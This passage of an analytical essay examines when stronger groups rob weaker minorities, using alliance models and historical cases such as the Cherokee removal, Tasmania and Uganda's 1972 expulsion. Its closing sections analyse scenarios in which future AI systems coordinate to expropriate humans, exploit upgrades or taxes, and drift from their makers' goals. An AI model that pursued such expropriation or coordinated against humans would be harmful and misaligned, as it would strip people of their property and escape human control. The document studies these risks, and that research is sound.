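The killing of /Twi resembles the case in which the 3, the 4 and the 5 remove the 10. It shows that weaker people can stop a strong individual, but also how helpless one person is against a united band. /Twi was a minority of one, and the same alliance could have killed a harmless man if his neighbours had agreed.

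Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*, simulated how such alliances might have emerged. In their model, individuals with different fighting abilities repeatedly get into conflicts, and others who notice may help either side. Those who win together like each other more afterwards, and opponents like each other less. Individuals are more likely to help those they like in later fights, but these feelings fade with time.

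In the simulation, a coalition's size matters more than the individual ability of its members. Its strength is their average ability multiplied by the square of their number. Three fighters of ability 4 therefore have a strength of 36, while a single fighter of ability 10 has a strength of 10. The three win about 78 percent of the time (36/46).

Alliances usually form if the group is large, its members notice many of the fights and intervene readily, and their feelings fade slowly. A small increase in one of these conditions may take the group suddenly from no alliances to a very strong one. Alliances do not necessarily produce equality, because several rival alliances often form and members of a strong alliance do much better than everyone else.

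A single alliance of the whole group emerged only after Gavrilets and colleagues added inheritance to the simulation, so that each newcomer took over the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model. Such an alliance could then form within several generations. The simulation shows that this could have happened among early humans, but not that it did.

The simulated individuals help people they like without considering which side will win or whom the winners will attack next. Gavrilets and colleagues chose this rule because predicting fights with many participants and changing alliances would be very hard for apes and hunter-gatherers. An alliance against bullies can therefore arise from habit and friendship, without the long chains of reasoning in Acemoglu's model.

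### Foresight and loyalty

In that model, the player with 4 has to think two steps ahead. If it considers only the first, it will help the player with 5 remove the player with 3, because its share immediately rises from 4/12 to 4/9. In a larger society, people would have to predict a series of hypothetical coalitions, which hardly anyone can do. A simpler rule of thumb, such as "people who rob their neighbours will rob me too", may often lead them to the same choice. Someone who expects to become weaker has a further reason to follow this rule, and Assadi thinks this would be true of AI systems that expect to become obsolete.

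The most important assumption for minorities is that nobody feels any special loyalty. If the players with 3 and 4 units of power are brothers who would never attack each other, they act as a single group with 7 of the 12 units and can safely remove the player with 5. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by treating any group that has solved its internal conflicts as one player. A shared religion or nationality can unite the 98 in the same way, and they can then rob the 2 as easily as the player with 5 units removes the player with 1.

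## What the historical record shows about attacks on minorities

A majority united by religion or nationality may be able to rob a minority safely. To find out how often majorities do this, someone has to count both the attacks and the occasions when a group could have attacked but didn't.

### How rare attacks are

Before they built their model of groups that police their own members, Fearon and Laitin counted how often neighbouring ethnic groups fought each other in Africa, a continent with a reputation for ethnic conflict. Between 1960 and 1979, about 5 in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring groups fought in a given year.

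A group with five neighbours would still have about a 22 percent chance of at least one such fight in a century, if the risk from each is constant and independent of the others. Fearon and Laitin relied on recorded incidents, so the true rate was probably higher.

Mass killing is also rare. The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, forecasts the risk of it by country. Its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. On average, a new one begins in about 1.4 percent of countries, or roughly two, each year. The next edition, published in December 2025, gave a similar figure of one or two countries a year, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries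 at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

The risk is concentrated in a few countries. When the project tested its model on past data, about two-thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were among the 30 the model had ranked highest. Since the ranking covers 168 countries, this implies a yearly risk of about 5 percent in the top 30 and about 0.6 percent elsewhere. In the December 2025 edition, India had the highest estimate among countries without a mass killing already under way, a 7.5 percent chance of one starting before the end of 2026.

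A few attacks can still kill an enormous number of people. The Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that armed groups killed more than 76,000 people in one-sided violence against civilians in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Most of them died in Sudan.

### What the counts leave out

The Early Warning Project estimates only the risk of new mass killings. Seven of its 15 highest-ranked countries for 2024–25 already had a mass killing in progress. The project excludes killings across a border and countries with fewer than 500,000 people, and it warns that its data may be poor where governments keep observers out.

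The threshold of 1,000 deaths matters most for small minorities, since the killing of an entire community of 900 would not be counted. British settlers in Tasmania never killed 1,000 Aboriginal people in a single year, because too few were left by the time the fighting was at its worst, so those killings would not count. Uganda's expulsion of nearly all its Asians in 1972 would not count either, because few people died.

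Discrimination does not count as an attack in these figures either. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* lists the share of the population that suffers discrimination as one of its model's possible warning signs. A minority can lose its land over fifty years through biased courts and sales under pressure, without any killing. So these figures show that mass killing and open fighting between groups are rare, but they are much weaker evidence that partial expropriation is rare. Partial expropriation is probably far more common than either.

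The historical record also has a survivorship problem, because a minority that has been expelled or destroyed can no longer be attacked. England expelled its Jews in 1290 and did not readmit them until 1656, so a historian who counted attacks on Jews in England would find more than 350 years without one.

To see how large this effect can be, imagine 100 towns that each have a minority. In 10 of them, the majority has a 20 percent chance each year of driving the minority out, and in the other 90 the chance is 0.1 percent. In the first year, about 2.1 percent of the minorities lose their homes. After twenty years, almost no minorities remain in the 10 dangerous towns, and the yearly rate among the remaining minorities has fallen to about 0.13 percent, although no majority has become more tolerant.

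Chroniclers also introduce the opposite bias, because they write about massacres and seldom about quiet years. Counting the quiet years, as Fearon and Laitin did, removes that bias, but it can't correct for minorities that no longer exist. Low modern rates of attack may partly reflect how many groups earlier majorities had already destroyed or absorbed.

### Trade that others could not copy

Economists have studied why most minorities are safe by comparing places where a minority was useful to its neighbours with places where it was not, since the frequency of attacks alone does not explain their safety.

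Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied riots between Hindus and Muslims in South Asian towns. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had an advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean, because the pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants from many countries together. Hindus in a port could neither copy this advantage nor seize it by force. Any Muslim could enter the trade fairly easily, so Muslim merchants competed with one another and their Hindu customers got a share of the gains.

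In Jha's model, locals are tied to the town, while outsiders could make a living elsewhere. If both sell cloth, a strong local who attacks an outsider gets his goods and may also drive away a competitor. But if the outsider sells spices that the local needs, his departure makes spices more expensive for years. The local therefore has less reason to attack, unless he can learn to import spices himself or take over the business by force.

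Towns that had been medieval ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other towns between 1850 and 1950, two centuries after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade. They were about 25 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar towns to have any religious riot in that period. They were also poorer and more mixed, which researchers usually associate with more violence.

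Jha uses the coastline to test whether Muslim traders simply chose towns that were already tolerant. Ships needed shelter from storms, so towns with natural harbours were more likely to become medieval ports whatever their inhabitants thought of Muslims. These ports were just as peaceful as other medieval ports. Medieval ports that later silted up also remained more peaceful, so continuing trade cannot explain the difference. Modern ports without a medieval past had no such advantage.

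Jha thinks the trading relationship could restrain people long after it ended because it left behind institutions. In some ports Hindus and Muslims kept to complementary occupations, and in others they set up organisations that shared profits and built trust. Craft skills were associated with less violence in the ports but more in inland towns, where Hindu and Muslim artisans had competed for the same patrons.

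From 1950 to 1995 medieval ports were still about half as prone to riots as other towns. The gap had narrowed, which Jha attributes partly to the ethnic cleansing that accompanied the partition of India and Pakistan in 1947. Towns that had driven out their minority had fewer people left to attack, so they looked more peaceful. Even so, an earlier version of Jha's paper, *Trade, Institutions and Religious Tolerance*, found that violence during the 2002 Gujarat riots was less widespread in the old ports.

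### When a minority's work can be copied

Jha's argument also implies that a minority becomes less safe if the majority learns to do the minority's work. *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali 2018) tested this in Germany. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but let Jews do so, and Jews were better educated than most Christians, so lending became their main occupation. After the Reformation of 1517, Protestant regions tolerated Christian lenders and expanded schooling. Jews there had to compete with Christians, while Jews in Catholic regions kept their special role as lenders.

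Becker and Pascali collected records for more than 2,000 German cities, with one observation per century from 1300 to 1900. Killings and expulsions of Jews became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. Books with antisemitic titles, which they counted for 1450 to 1600, followed the same pattern.

The Reformation changed more than lending, however. In *On the Jews and Their Lies* (1543), Martin Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues, expel Jews for good, and confiscate their cash, silver and gold. If Protestants turned on Jews because of sermons, competition would not explain the finding. Becker and Pascali therefore compared cities where Jews had been lenders before 1517 with cities where they had not. The table illustrates the method with invented figures for the percentage of cities that persecuted Jews in a century.

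| Cities | Catholic: before, after | Protestant: before, after | Extra rise in Protestant cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews had been lenders | 10, 8 | 10, 16 | 8 points |
| Jews had not been lenders | 10, 8 | 10, 10 | 2 points |

Sermons that affected both kinds of city alike could account for only 2 of the 8 points in the first row. In the real data, the shift came largely from cities where Jews had been lenders. Preaching alone also does not easily explain why the rise was greater under Calvinist rulers than under Lutheran ones, since Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther and friendlier to lending at interest.

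The weakest part of Becker and Pascali's argument is that they have no direct measure of competition in the decades just after the Reformation. Their direct measure is from 1882, when Jews had a smaller share of banking in the Protestant parts of Prussia than in the Catholic parts. Protestant counties also had smaller Jewish communities, and gave antisemitic parties more votes in the 1890s.

### Bad harvests and weak governments

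Useful work protects a minority only while the majority expects to keep benefiting from it. Two studies of the persecution of Jews examined what happened when something disrupted that expectation.

In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017), Robert Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama tested whether persecution was more likely after cold weather, which local attitudes to Jews could not have caused. They used data on 1,366 persecutions in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. In an ordinary five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2 percent chance of being persecuted. If growing seasons in the previous five years had been one standard deviation colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent. Sustained for a century, the lower risk would amount to about a one-in-three chance of persecution, and the higher risk to about an even chance.

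The effect was strongest where the soil was poor and the state was weak. A secure king could protect Jews through a bad year because he wanted to tax them later, while a weak ruler might need to appease his subjects at once or might be unable to stop them from attacking. Anderson and his co-authors think persecutions became less common over the centuries partly because states grew stronger and better-connected markets made local crop failures less disastrous.

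In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in Eastern Europe from 1800 to 1927. They found that pogroms broke out when a crop failure coincided with political turmoil, as in the years after the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 or during the revolutions of 1905 and 1917, and that they occurred where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. Crop failures alone did not cause pogroms.

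This is evidence against the theory that people attack minorities as scapegoats. If that theory were right, hungry peasants would also have attacked Jews in calm years, and would have attacked Jewish tailors as readily as Jewish lenders. Grosfeld and her co-authors explain the pattern by repeated dealings between lenders and peasants. After a bad harvest, a lender normally lets a peasant pay later, because both want the relationship to continue.

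Suppose a peasant owes 10 and cannot pay. The lender can take the peasant's livestock now, which would bring him 8, or wait a year and collect 12 if the peasant is still there and still willing to pay. If he puts the chance of that at 95 percent, waiting is worth 11.4 and he waits. If a revolution lowers the chance to 60 percent, waiting is worth only 7.2, so he demands the livestock. The peasant now faces ruin, and he no longer expects a loan next year from the man who is ruining him. (The figures are invented.)

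A lender is also unusually easy to rob, since much of his wealth consists of other people's promises to pay. In March 1190 a mob in York that included some of the local Jews' debtors attacked the Jewish community. About 150 Jews died, many of whom killed themselves to avoid capture. The attackers then went to the cathedral and burned the records of the debts, which were kept there. In 1194 the English Crown ordered officials to keep duplicate records of Jewish loans in guarded chests, so that killing a lender would no longer cancel what people owed him. The king also wanted the records to survive because he taxed the lenders and could claim a dead lender's debts.

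Moneylending protected Jews in Catholic Germany but exposed them to attack in revolutionary Russia. Both results fit the condition for leaving a weaker group alone, *r*/(1 − δ) ≥ *W*. The yearly benefit the group brings, *r*, is higher when it does work that nobody else can do and lower when it faces competition. The weight people give to later years, δ, falls when famine makes them care less about the future or turmoil makes it less certain. Debts owed to the group raise *W*, the value of what can be seized, just when the debtors are most desperate.

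All four studies fit that condition, but they measure riots, killings and expulsions rather than the loss of property itself. Three of them concern Jews in Europe, so they are not independent tests of a general law. The studies also cannot show that trade is the main reason most minorities survive, because they compare more dangerous places with less dangerous ones, and the medieval ports still had riots.

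### Four takings

Even conquerors usually leave people some property. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948, and that the Spanish conquistadors did not take everything from the peoples they defeated. Cases in which a stronger group took nearly everything show which protections had failed.

#### The Cherokee, 1828–1838

The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, but Georgia wanted their land more than their trade. From 1828 the state extended its laws over Cherokee territory and barred Indians from testifying in court against white people. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Neither Georgia nor President Jackson acted on the ruling. Soldiers marched about 16,000 Cherokees west in 1838, and by a common estimate some 4,000 died.

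The Cherokee had treaties and a favourable Supreme Court judgment, but no one to enforce them. The court had no soldiers, and the president, who commanded the army, favoured removal.

Many white Georgians gained from the seizure of Cherokee land, which the state gave away to them by lottery. In *Shocking Behavior* (2016), Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie traced the families of men who entered the 1832 lottery. They found that winners received land worth about as much as a typical man's total wealth, but that the winners' sons ended up no richer or better educated than the losers' sons.

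Assadi, who also blames racist ideology, argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it taught other Indian nations not to trust American offers and made later wars more costly. He may be right about the country as a whole. The war to remove the Seminoles from Florida under the same policy lasted from 1835 to 1842 and cost the federal government tens of millions of dollars. But taxpayers across the country paid for that war, while white Georgians got the Cherokee land and, like Olson's lobbies, bore only a small part of the cost.

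#### Tasmania, 1803–1847

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years before the British arrived in 1803. At that time, a few thousand Aboriginal people lived there in small groups. In the 1820s settlers moved onto the grasslands with their sheep, and open war followed.

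Aboriginal Tasmanians killed about 200 colonists. The killings frightened the settlers but did not deter them, and strengthened the demand to remove every Aboriginal person from the settled districts. As Hobbes described, the power to hurt others gave those others a reason to strike, and in this case it did not protect the Tasmanians.

Aboriginal people in Tasmania lacked nearly every protection. The settlers had convicts to work for them and did not depend on Aboriginal trade. The courts punished almost no one for killing Aboriginal people. In 1830 the British minister for the colonies warned that the extinction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians would stain Britain's reputation, but he was in London, months away by sea.

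Assadi overstates the case in saying that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. In the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving groups to stop fighting, apparently with promises that the colony did not keep. The colony sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died of disease, and fewer than 50 were alive by 1847. So the colony could make an agreement with the Tasmanians, but nothing forced it to keep one. Their descendants still live in Tasmania, many of them from families formed by Aboriginal women and sealers on nearby islands, although it is often said that the Tasmanians died out entirely.

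The settlers gained the grasslands, and wool became one of the colony's main exports. No economic collapse followed, and the settlers' own property remained as secure as before.

#### War Communism, 1918–1921

After taking power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from the peasants and suppressed private trade. In their 1919 programme, they set the abolition of money as an eventual goal. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population.

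Assadi offers this as proof of what happens when property becomes insecure, but Russia was also fighting a civil war after three years of world war, and war alone would have done great damage. The harvest is the best evidence for his view, because peasants who expected officials to take their surplus had little reason to sow more than they could eat. In 1921, after peasant uprisings and a revolt by sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax and allowed private trade again. A famine that began that year killed around 5 million people. The economy recovered over the following years, though peace also helped.

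Here the Bolsheviks, a minority, expropriated the peasants, who made up about four-fifths of the population. The peasants had no court or assembly that could restrain the government, but they had great leverage because the towns and the army depended on them for food. The Bolsheviks stayed in power but did not get most of what they had hoped to gain.

Another seizure in the same revolution fits the case of the 98 and the 2 much better. In 1917 and 1918, peasants took the estates of the landowners, a tiny and wealthy minority, with the new government's approval. The peasants gained from this for about twelve years, until Stalin's government took the land from them. A peasant who worried in 1917 that he might be next would have been right, but he would have had trouble predicting who would take his land.

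#### Uganda, 1972

In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had seized power in a coup the year before, gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. They were mostly descendants of Indian immigrants and made up less than 1 percent of the population, but they ran a large part of the country's trade and industry. Estimates of how many left range from about 50,000 to 80,000. They could take almost nothing with them, and officials refused to recognise the Ugandan citizenship of many who held it.

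Amin expelled Uganda's Asians even though the reasoning about future revenue favoured letting them stay. Their wealth was largely in shops, factories and stock, which he could seize. Jha cites South Asians in East Africa as a trading minority whose business was hard for outsiders to enter, unlike that of the Muslim merchants in the medieval ports. Few African Ugandans could join the trade or see themselves as sharing in its profits, so a promise to give them the shops was popular. No domestic institution could stop Amin. Britain protested and took in over 25,000 refugees but did not intervene.

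Amin gave many of the businesses to army officers and other supporters, who gained at first. Few of them knew how to run a business or replace the stock. Goods became scarce, and by the end of the decade manufacturing output had fallen by roughly two-thirds, though other aspects of Amin's misrule contributed to the decline. The economic losses did not quickly bring him down, and he stayed in power until Tanzania invaded in 1979. Later governments invited the exiles back and returned property to some of them.

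### Ideology

Self-interest explains much of what happened in Georgia and Tasmania, and it partly explains Amin's actions, which rewarded his supporters. It explains less well why some majorities destroyed a productive minority even though they knew they would be worse off as a result.

Between 1609 and 1614, Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, descendants of Muslims it had forced to convert to Christianity. The kingdom of Valencia lost more than a quarter of its people. Many of the Moriscos there were tenants of Christian nobles, who protested that the expulsion would ruin their estates. Such objections had helped keep the Moriscos in place for decades, but this time the Crown overrode them. It feared that the Moriscos would help a Muslim invasion, although by then they were in no position to threaten Spain. Many officials simply wanted a country with no trace of Islam.

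In Nazi Germany, the extreme case, Jews were less than 1 percent of the population in 1933. In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (2021), Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger studied large companies that lost Jewish managers after the Nazis took power. The companies' share prices fell and stayed lower for years, and they lost market value equal to about 1.8 percent of Germany's national product. But the state and many ordinary Germans profited from stolen homes, shops and savings, so greed played a part in the persecution.

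In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district of occupied Poland within two days. Greed cannot explain these killings, because the prisoners had nothing left to steal and many had been making goods for the German war effort when Germany was desperately short of labour. The SS had some fear of revolt after prisoners rose up at the Treblinka and Sobibor camps, but its own earlier murders had created that danger.

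A defender of the rational accounts can add hatred to the calculation. In the earlier example of a minority that contributes 8 a year and owns 100, δ had to be at least 0.92. If the majority also values being rid of the minority at 100, the required δ rises to 0.96. This is coherent, but it explains attacks only if we can measure the hatred separately. Otherwise we could explain any massacre after the fact by assuming the killers hated their victims enough.

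It may be more useful to think of ideology as changing what people believe. The Nazis told Germans that Jews lived off the nation, and Amin accused the Asians of sabotaging Uganda's economy. If people believe that a minority costs them 2 a year when it really contributes 8, they expect to be better off without it. Patience then makes them more dangerous to the minority, because they put more weight on the imaginary future gains.

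Ideology can also coordinate attackers. In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM called for the killing of Tutsis, who were about a tenth of the population. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of the participation in the genocide. Organised militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could hear the station, as we would expect if people were more willing to join when they thought others would. Assadi cites the political scientist Allan Stam for another interpretation, in which the killers used forces built up as a deterrent. The government that organised the genocide gained nothing lasting, because it lost the civil war and fled within about three months.

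Some of the hatred may have begun in economic rivalry, as Becker and Pascali's findings suggest, but it can last for centuries after the rivalry ends. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German cities whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death, around 1348, were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Many of those cities had no Jews for hundreds of years in between, so competition with Jewish neighbours cannot have sustained the hostility. They found that the hostility persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. In a later paper, they showed that Nazi indoctrination between 1933 and 1945 still had large effects on Germans' beliefs about Jews in 1996 and 2006.

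An ideology that clearly defines its victims also makes other people less afraid of being next. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jewish. He became an opponent when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. By then the regime controlled the police and the courts, and it held him in prisons and concentration camps from 1937 until 1945.

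## AI and human property: the argument from shared law, 2009 to 2026

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could one day live among far more capable machines as retired people live among workers. He had just attended a workshop where most of the two dozen participants agreed that future robots must have the right values. In his blog post "Prefer Law to Values", he replied that it mattered more that robots and humans share a law both could accept.

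Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could earn a living and did not have to fear theft, and they would care much less about how its people answered surveys on values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would worry less about finding work but just as much about theft. Hanson expected humans to work alongside robots at first and to retire once robots were vastly more capable. Their savings would then let them live comfortably in a very rich world.

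Hanson argued that robots would need some law to keep the peace among themselves, and that humans would be safe if robots used the same law with them. Like Hume's account of property, his proposal leaves open who the convention includes. Robots may need property law without needing one that covers humans.

### Why the young do not rob the old

Workers in most countries outnumber retirees and could vote to confiscate their savings. Critics of the comparison between retirees and humans living among AIs give three reasons why workers don't do this. Young people expect to grow old, they care about their parents, and they find it hard to coordinate against older people, who have had decades to accumulate money and influence. The critics think that only the third reason might apply to AIs, and that AIs much more intelligent than humans would soon learn to coordinate.

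The third reason is probably the weakest even among humans, since a parliament can cut pensions by an ordinary vote. The second could apply to AIs if their makers trained them to care about people. But humans would then be relying on the AIs' values, and Hanson wanted an arrangement that didn't depend on those values.

His argument therefore needs an equivalent of old age. Assadi proposes one in his post on AI property rights, which he last edited in January 2026. He thinks AIs will also expect to become useless one day.

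### From Alaska to AI

Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to own property and be paid for their work. (He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.) He told Filan in February 2026 that he meant later AIs with goals that stay much the same from one situation to another, not the AIs of that time.

He argues that AIs with these rights would save, invest and trade with one another, and so come to depend on secure property. If a group of AIs then took everything humans own, every other owner would learn that a strong enough coalition can abolish property rights. Each AI would fear being next, or at least expect its trading partners to invest less, so it would have a selfish reason to oppose the robbery. Assadi gives the same reason for the other 49 states' restraint towards Alaska.

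None of these steps requires humans to do anything useful. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property and contract rights, but their case relies on AIs wanting to trade for human labour. Assadi thinks that humans could live entirely on income from land and shares, and that robbing them would still weaken the system that protects AIs.

Even a small fear of being robbed later can deter people from robbing a minority if they would gain little from it. Someone in the other 49 states who owns $300,000 would get $3,000 as his share of Alaska's wealth, but the robbery would cancel that gain if it raised his own chance of losing everything by about 1 percentage point. For AIs, the break-even increase in risk equals the human share of total wealth. If humans own 5 percent, an AI that would get an equal share of the proceeds should refuse if the robbery adds more than 5 percentage points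 to its own risk. Assadi told Filan that he expects AIs to own most property eventually, in which case even a slight fear would be enough to deter them.

But robbing humans may not increase an AI's own risk of being robbed. Filan pointed out that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, so a law that failed to protect Alaskans could also fail to protect him. An AI that does valuable work is in a very different position from a human who does none.

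Another difficulty is who would build AIs that keep their own wages. Assadi first told Filan that companies would train them to hand most of the money back. Filan replied that a company able to do this could presumably also train them to leave humans alone, so property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi partly agreed. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, meaning that their makers can give them the goals they choose, but he thinks later generations will drift away from those goals. Property rights would be a safeguard for when that happens. If alignment turned out to be hard, the proposal would slow AI development, because companies would have less reason to build AIs at all. He also suggested a compromise in which the maker keeps a stake in the AI's earnings.

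### Three rival rules

The argument works only if AIs would find it too difficult to replace existing property rules. Assadi names three alternatives that would leave humans out: rules under which a single superintelligence owns everything, rules that protect only those who can coordinate at a superhuman level, and rules that protect all AIs but no humans.

Assadi concedes that property rights would not restrain a single superintelligence, because it would have no other owners to reassure. They also would not restrain a group of AIs that could act together perfectly.

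The rule that protects only AIs is the most troubling, because it requires only that AIs regard the line between themselves and humans as the natural place to stop, not a sudden breakthrough or perfect coordination. Assadi replies that few of the world's many natural divisions lead to war. AIs working in different firms and countries might have more in common with their human colleagues than with rival AIs. He thinks the line between humans and AIs would become much more important if AIs had no rights, since they would then share a grievance. In Haiti, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after a successful slave revolt.

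Gradual change could also blur the line between human and AI property. If humans and AIs own shares in the same companies and lend to the same banks, taking only the humans' assets means rewriting the records that the AIs' own claims depend on. But governments have often taken one group's property and left the rest alone. Nazi Germany took Jewish property while other Germans kept theirs, and an AI registry could presumably sort owners at least as accurately.

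The opposing view appears in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The supplement argues that two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. One AI also wouldn't necessarily distrust another for robbing humans, just as a farmer's neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them because he takes eggs from his hen.

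The history of attacks on minorities mostly supports the reply about the hen. People feel safest joining an attack on a group they could never belong to, and no AI will ever become human. Assadi's case therefore depends on AIs seeing the victims of a robbery as obsolete owners who happen to be human.

### Why not exclude only the unproductive?

Filan raised a version of this problem in their conversation. Suppose three kinds of AI, from the fairly capable A to the extremely capable C, all do useful work. They could agree to expropriate anyone who produces nothing. Humans would lose everything, but even the A AIs would have no reason to worry, because they still work.

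Assadi answered that better models will eventually replace the A AIs, which will then be in the same position as humans, living on their savings. A rule that only workers may own things is bad for anyone who expects to stop working. Even if technical progress ended, he added, changes in fashion could make an AI obsolete, just as an expert in making one kind of toy bracelet loses his trade when children want another. He also wondered whether AIs might simply like to retire, though he did not want to rely on that.

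This restores the first of the three reasons that protect retired people, provided AIs cannot escape obsolescence. Filan suggested that they might, because engineers can record how they trained an AI, inspect every part of it, and could design it from the start to be easy to improve. An A AI that expects to become a B and then a C has much less reason to fear a rule against the unproductive.

Upgrades can undermine Assadi's answer even if they sometimes fail. Suppose that after AIs rob humans, any AI that becomes obsolete has a 50 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing everything. An AI with a 90 percent chance of a successful upgrade would then face a 5 percent risk of losing everything, which just cancels its gain from robbing humans who own 5 percent of all wealth. The table shows the break-even chance of a successful upgrade for other human shares of wealth.

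| Human share of all wealth | Gain to the AIs | Chance of a successful upgrade above which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 30% | 43% | 40% |

By this reckoning, humans are in most danger if AIs learn to upgrade themselves while humans are still rich. The table also doesn't discount future losses. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 a year, a loss 50 years away counts for about 8 percent of its full size, so an AI that expects a long career has less reason to refuse.

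An AI might also avoid expropriation without upgrading itself. If it cares only about achieving some goal, it can give its property to a newer AI with the same goal. By the time the older AI is obsolete, it no longer owns anything worth taking. Humans similarly leave money to their children, but children do not reliably share their parents' goals.

Assadi responded to Filan by asking why humans couldn't be upgraded as well. A digital emulation, a working copy of a person's mind on a computer, would have many of the same advantages as an AI. Filan agreed, but noted that engineers could design AIs to be easy to improve, while the human brain did not evolve that way. Assadi thinks it would be enough for human upgrades to be possible, even if they cost much more. That seems too optimistic, because the upgrades would have to become available before AIs were able to take everything, and they would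 not protect people who preferred not to be upgraded.

### Could weaker AIs protect humans?

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to be replaced. Filan imagined a workforce of 60 percent such AIs and 40 percent weaker ones, with humans doing no work. Assadi replied that the strongest AIs would still need the weaker ones, who might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything.

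Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which human owners receive 10, the weaker AIs 30 and the strongest AIs 60. The strongest AIs would gain 10 by taking the human share. If the weaker AIs then demanded 40 to make up for the added risk, that gain would disappear. But the strongest could offer them 4 of the 10 in advance, as the ruler in Weingast's model pays one group to accept the robbery of another. The weaker AIs would then have 34 and the strongest 66. The humans' safety would depend on how much the weaker AIs worried about that risk.

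Filan also saw that the strongest AIs could go on to rob the weaker ones. An AI could run copies of itself on its victims' computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs that expected an attack could threaten to leave nothing worth stealing. He also thought a good economy might always use small, cheap models for simple repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would have to replace the ones they had destroyed.

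This defence needs many different AIs, but having more AIs also means having more potential robbers. Filan worried that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of starting to expropriate humans, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one starts is about 10 percent with 20 AIs and 63 percent with 200. Assadi admitted that this was somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police one another, as the federal government should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. This raises the same problem as before, since an AI will give up resources to punish a robber only if it thinks the robbery threatens AIs too.

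### A tax that applies to everyone

AIs could also take most of what humans have without breaking any rule of property. Suppose they vote for a tax on land equal to 80 percent of the rent it could earn. A person lives in a flat that would bring 100,000 a year as space for computers, and he has an income of 50,000 from his shares. He owes 80,000 and must sell, and he will not get much for the flat because the buyer will have to pay the tax as well. (The figures are invented.)

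AIs would have to pay the tax too, but sharing the tax would protect humans less than it usually protects a minority, because AIs would use land to earn the money for the tax, while humans would use it to live on. AIs that feared being expropriated next would also have little reason to object, as long as they expected to keep using land productively.

Humans could reduce the danger by owning shares that grow with the economy, so that their incomes keep up with the tax. But AIs could raise the rate again, and a vote on tax rates does not frighten other owners as much as open seizure does. Even if Assadi is right about total expropriation, humans could still lose a great deal.

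### Animals, ants and the ice-cream seller

People who expect AIs to rob humans often point to how humans treat animals. According to If Anyone Builds It, humans did not respect the dodo's property, and until fairly recently they often did not respect the property of people from other cultures. The laws that protect pets and wild places reflect what humans happen to like.

Grace (2023), a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that AIs would relate to humans as humans relate to ants. She asks why humans don't trade with ants, and rejects the usual answer that ants have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes or chase away other insects. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could be paid about $5 a day, and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Humans can't hire them because they have no way to explain the job or the wage. If they could communicate,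 even a simple trade, in which the ants left the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not arise.

Grace concedes that humans may one day be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. Her point is therefore mainly about trade, and it applies less to people who own property but have no useful work to offer. Communication makes an agreement possible, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to want one, and the Cherokee lost their land even though they had treaties.

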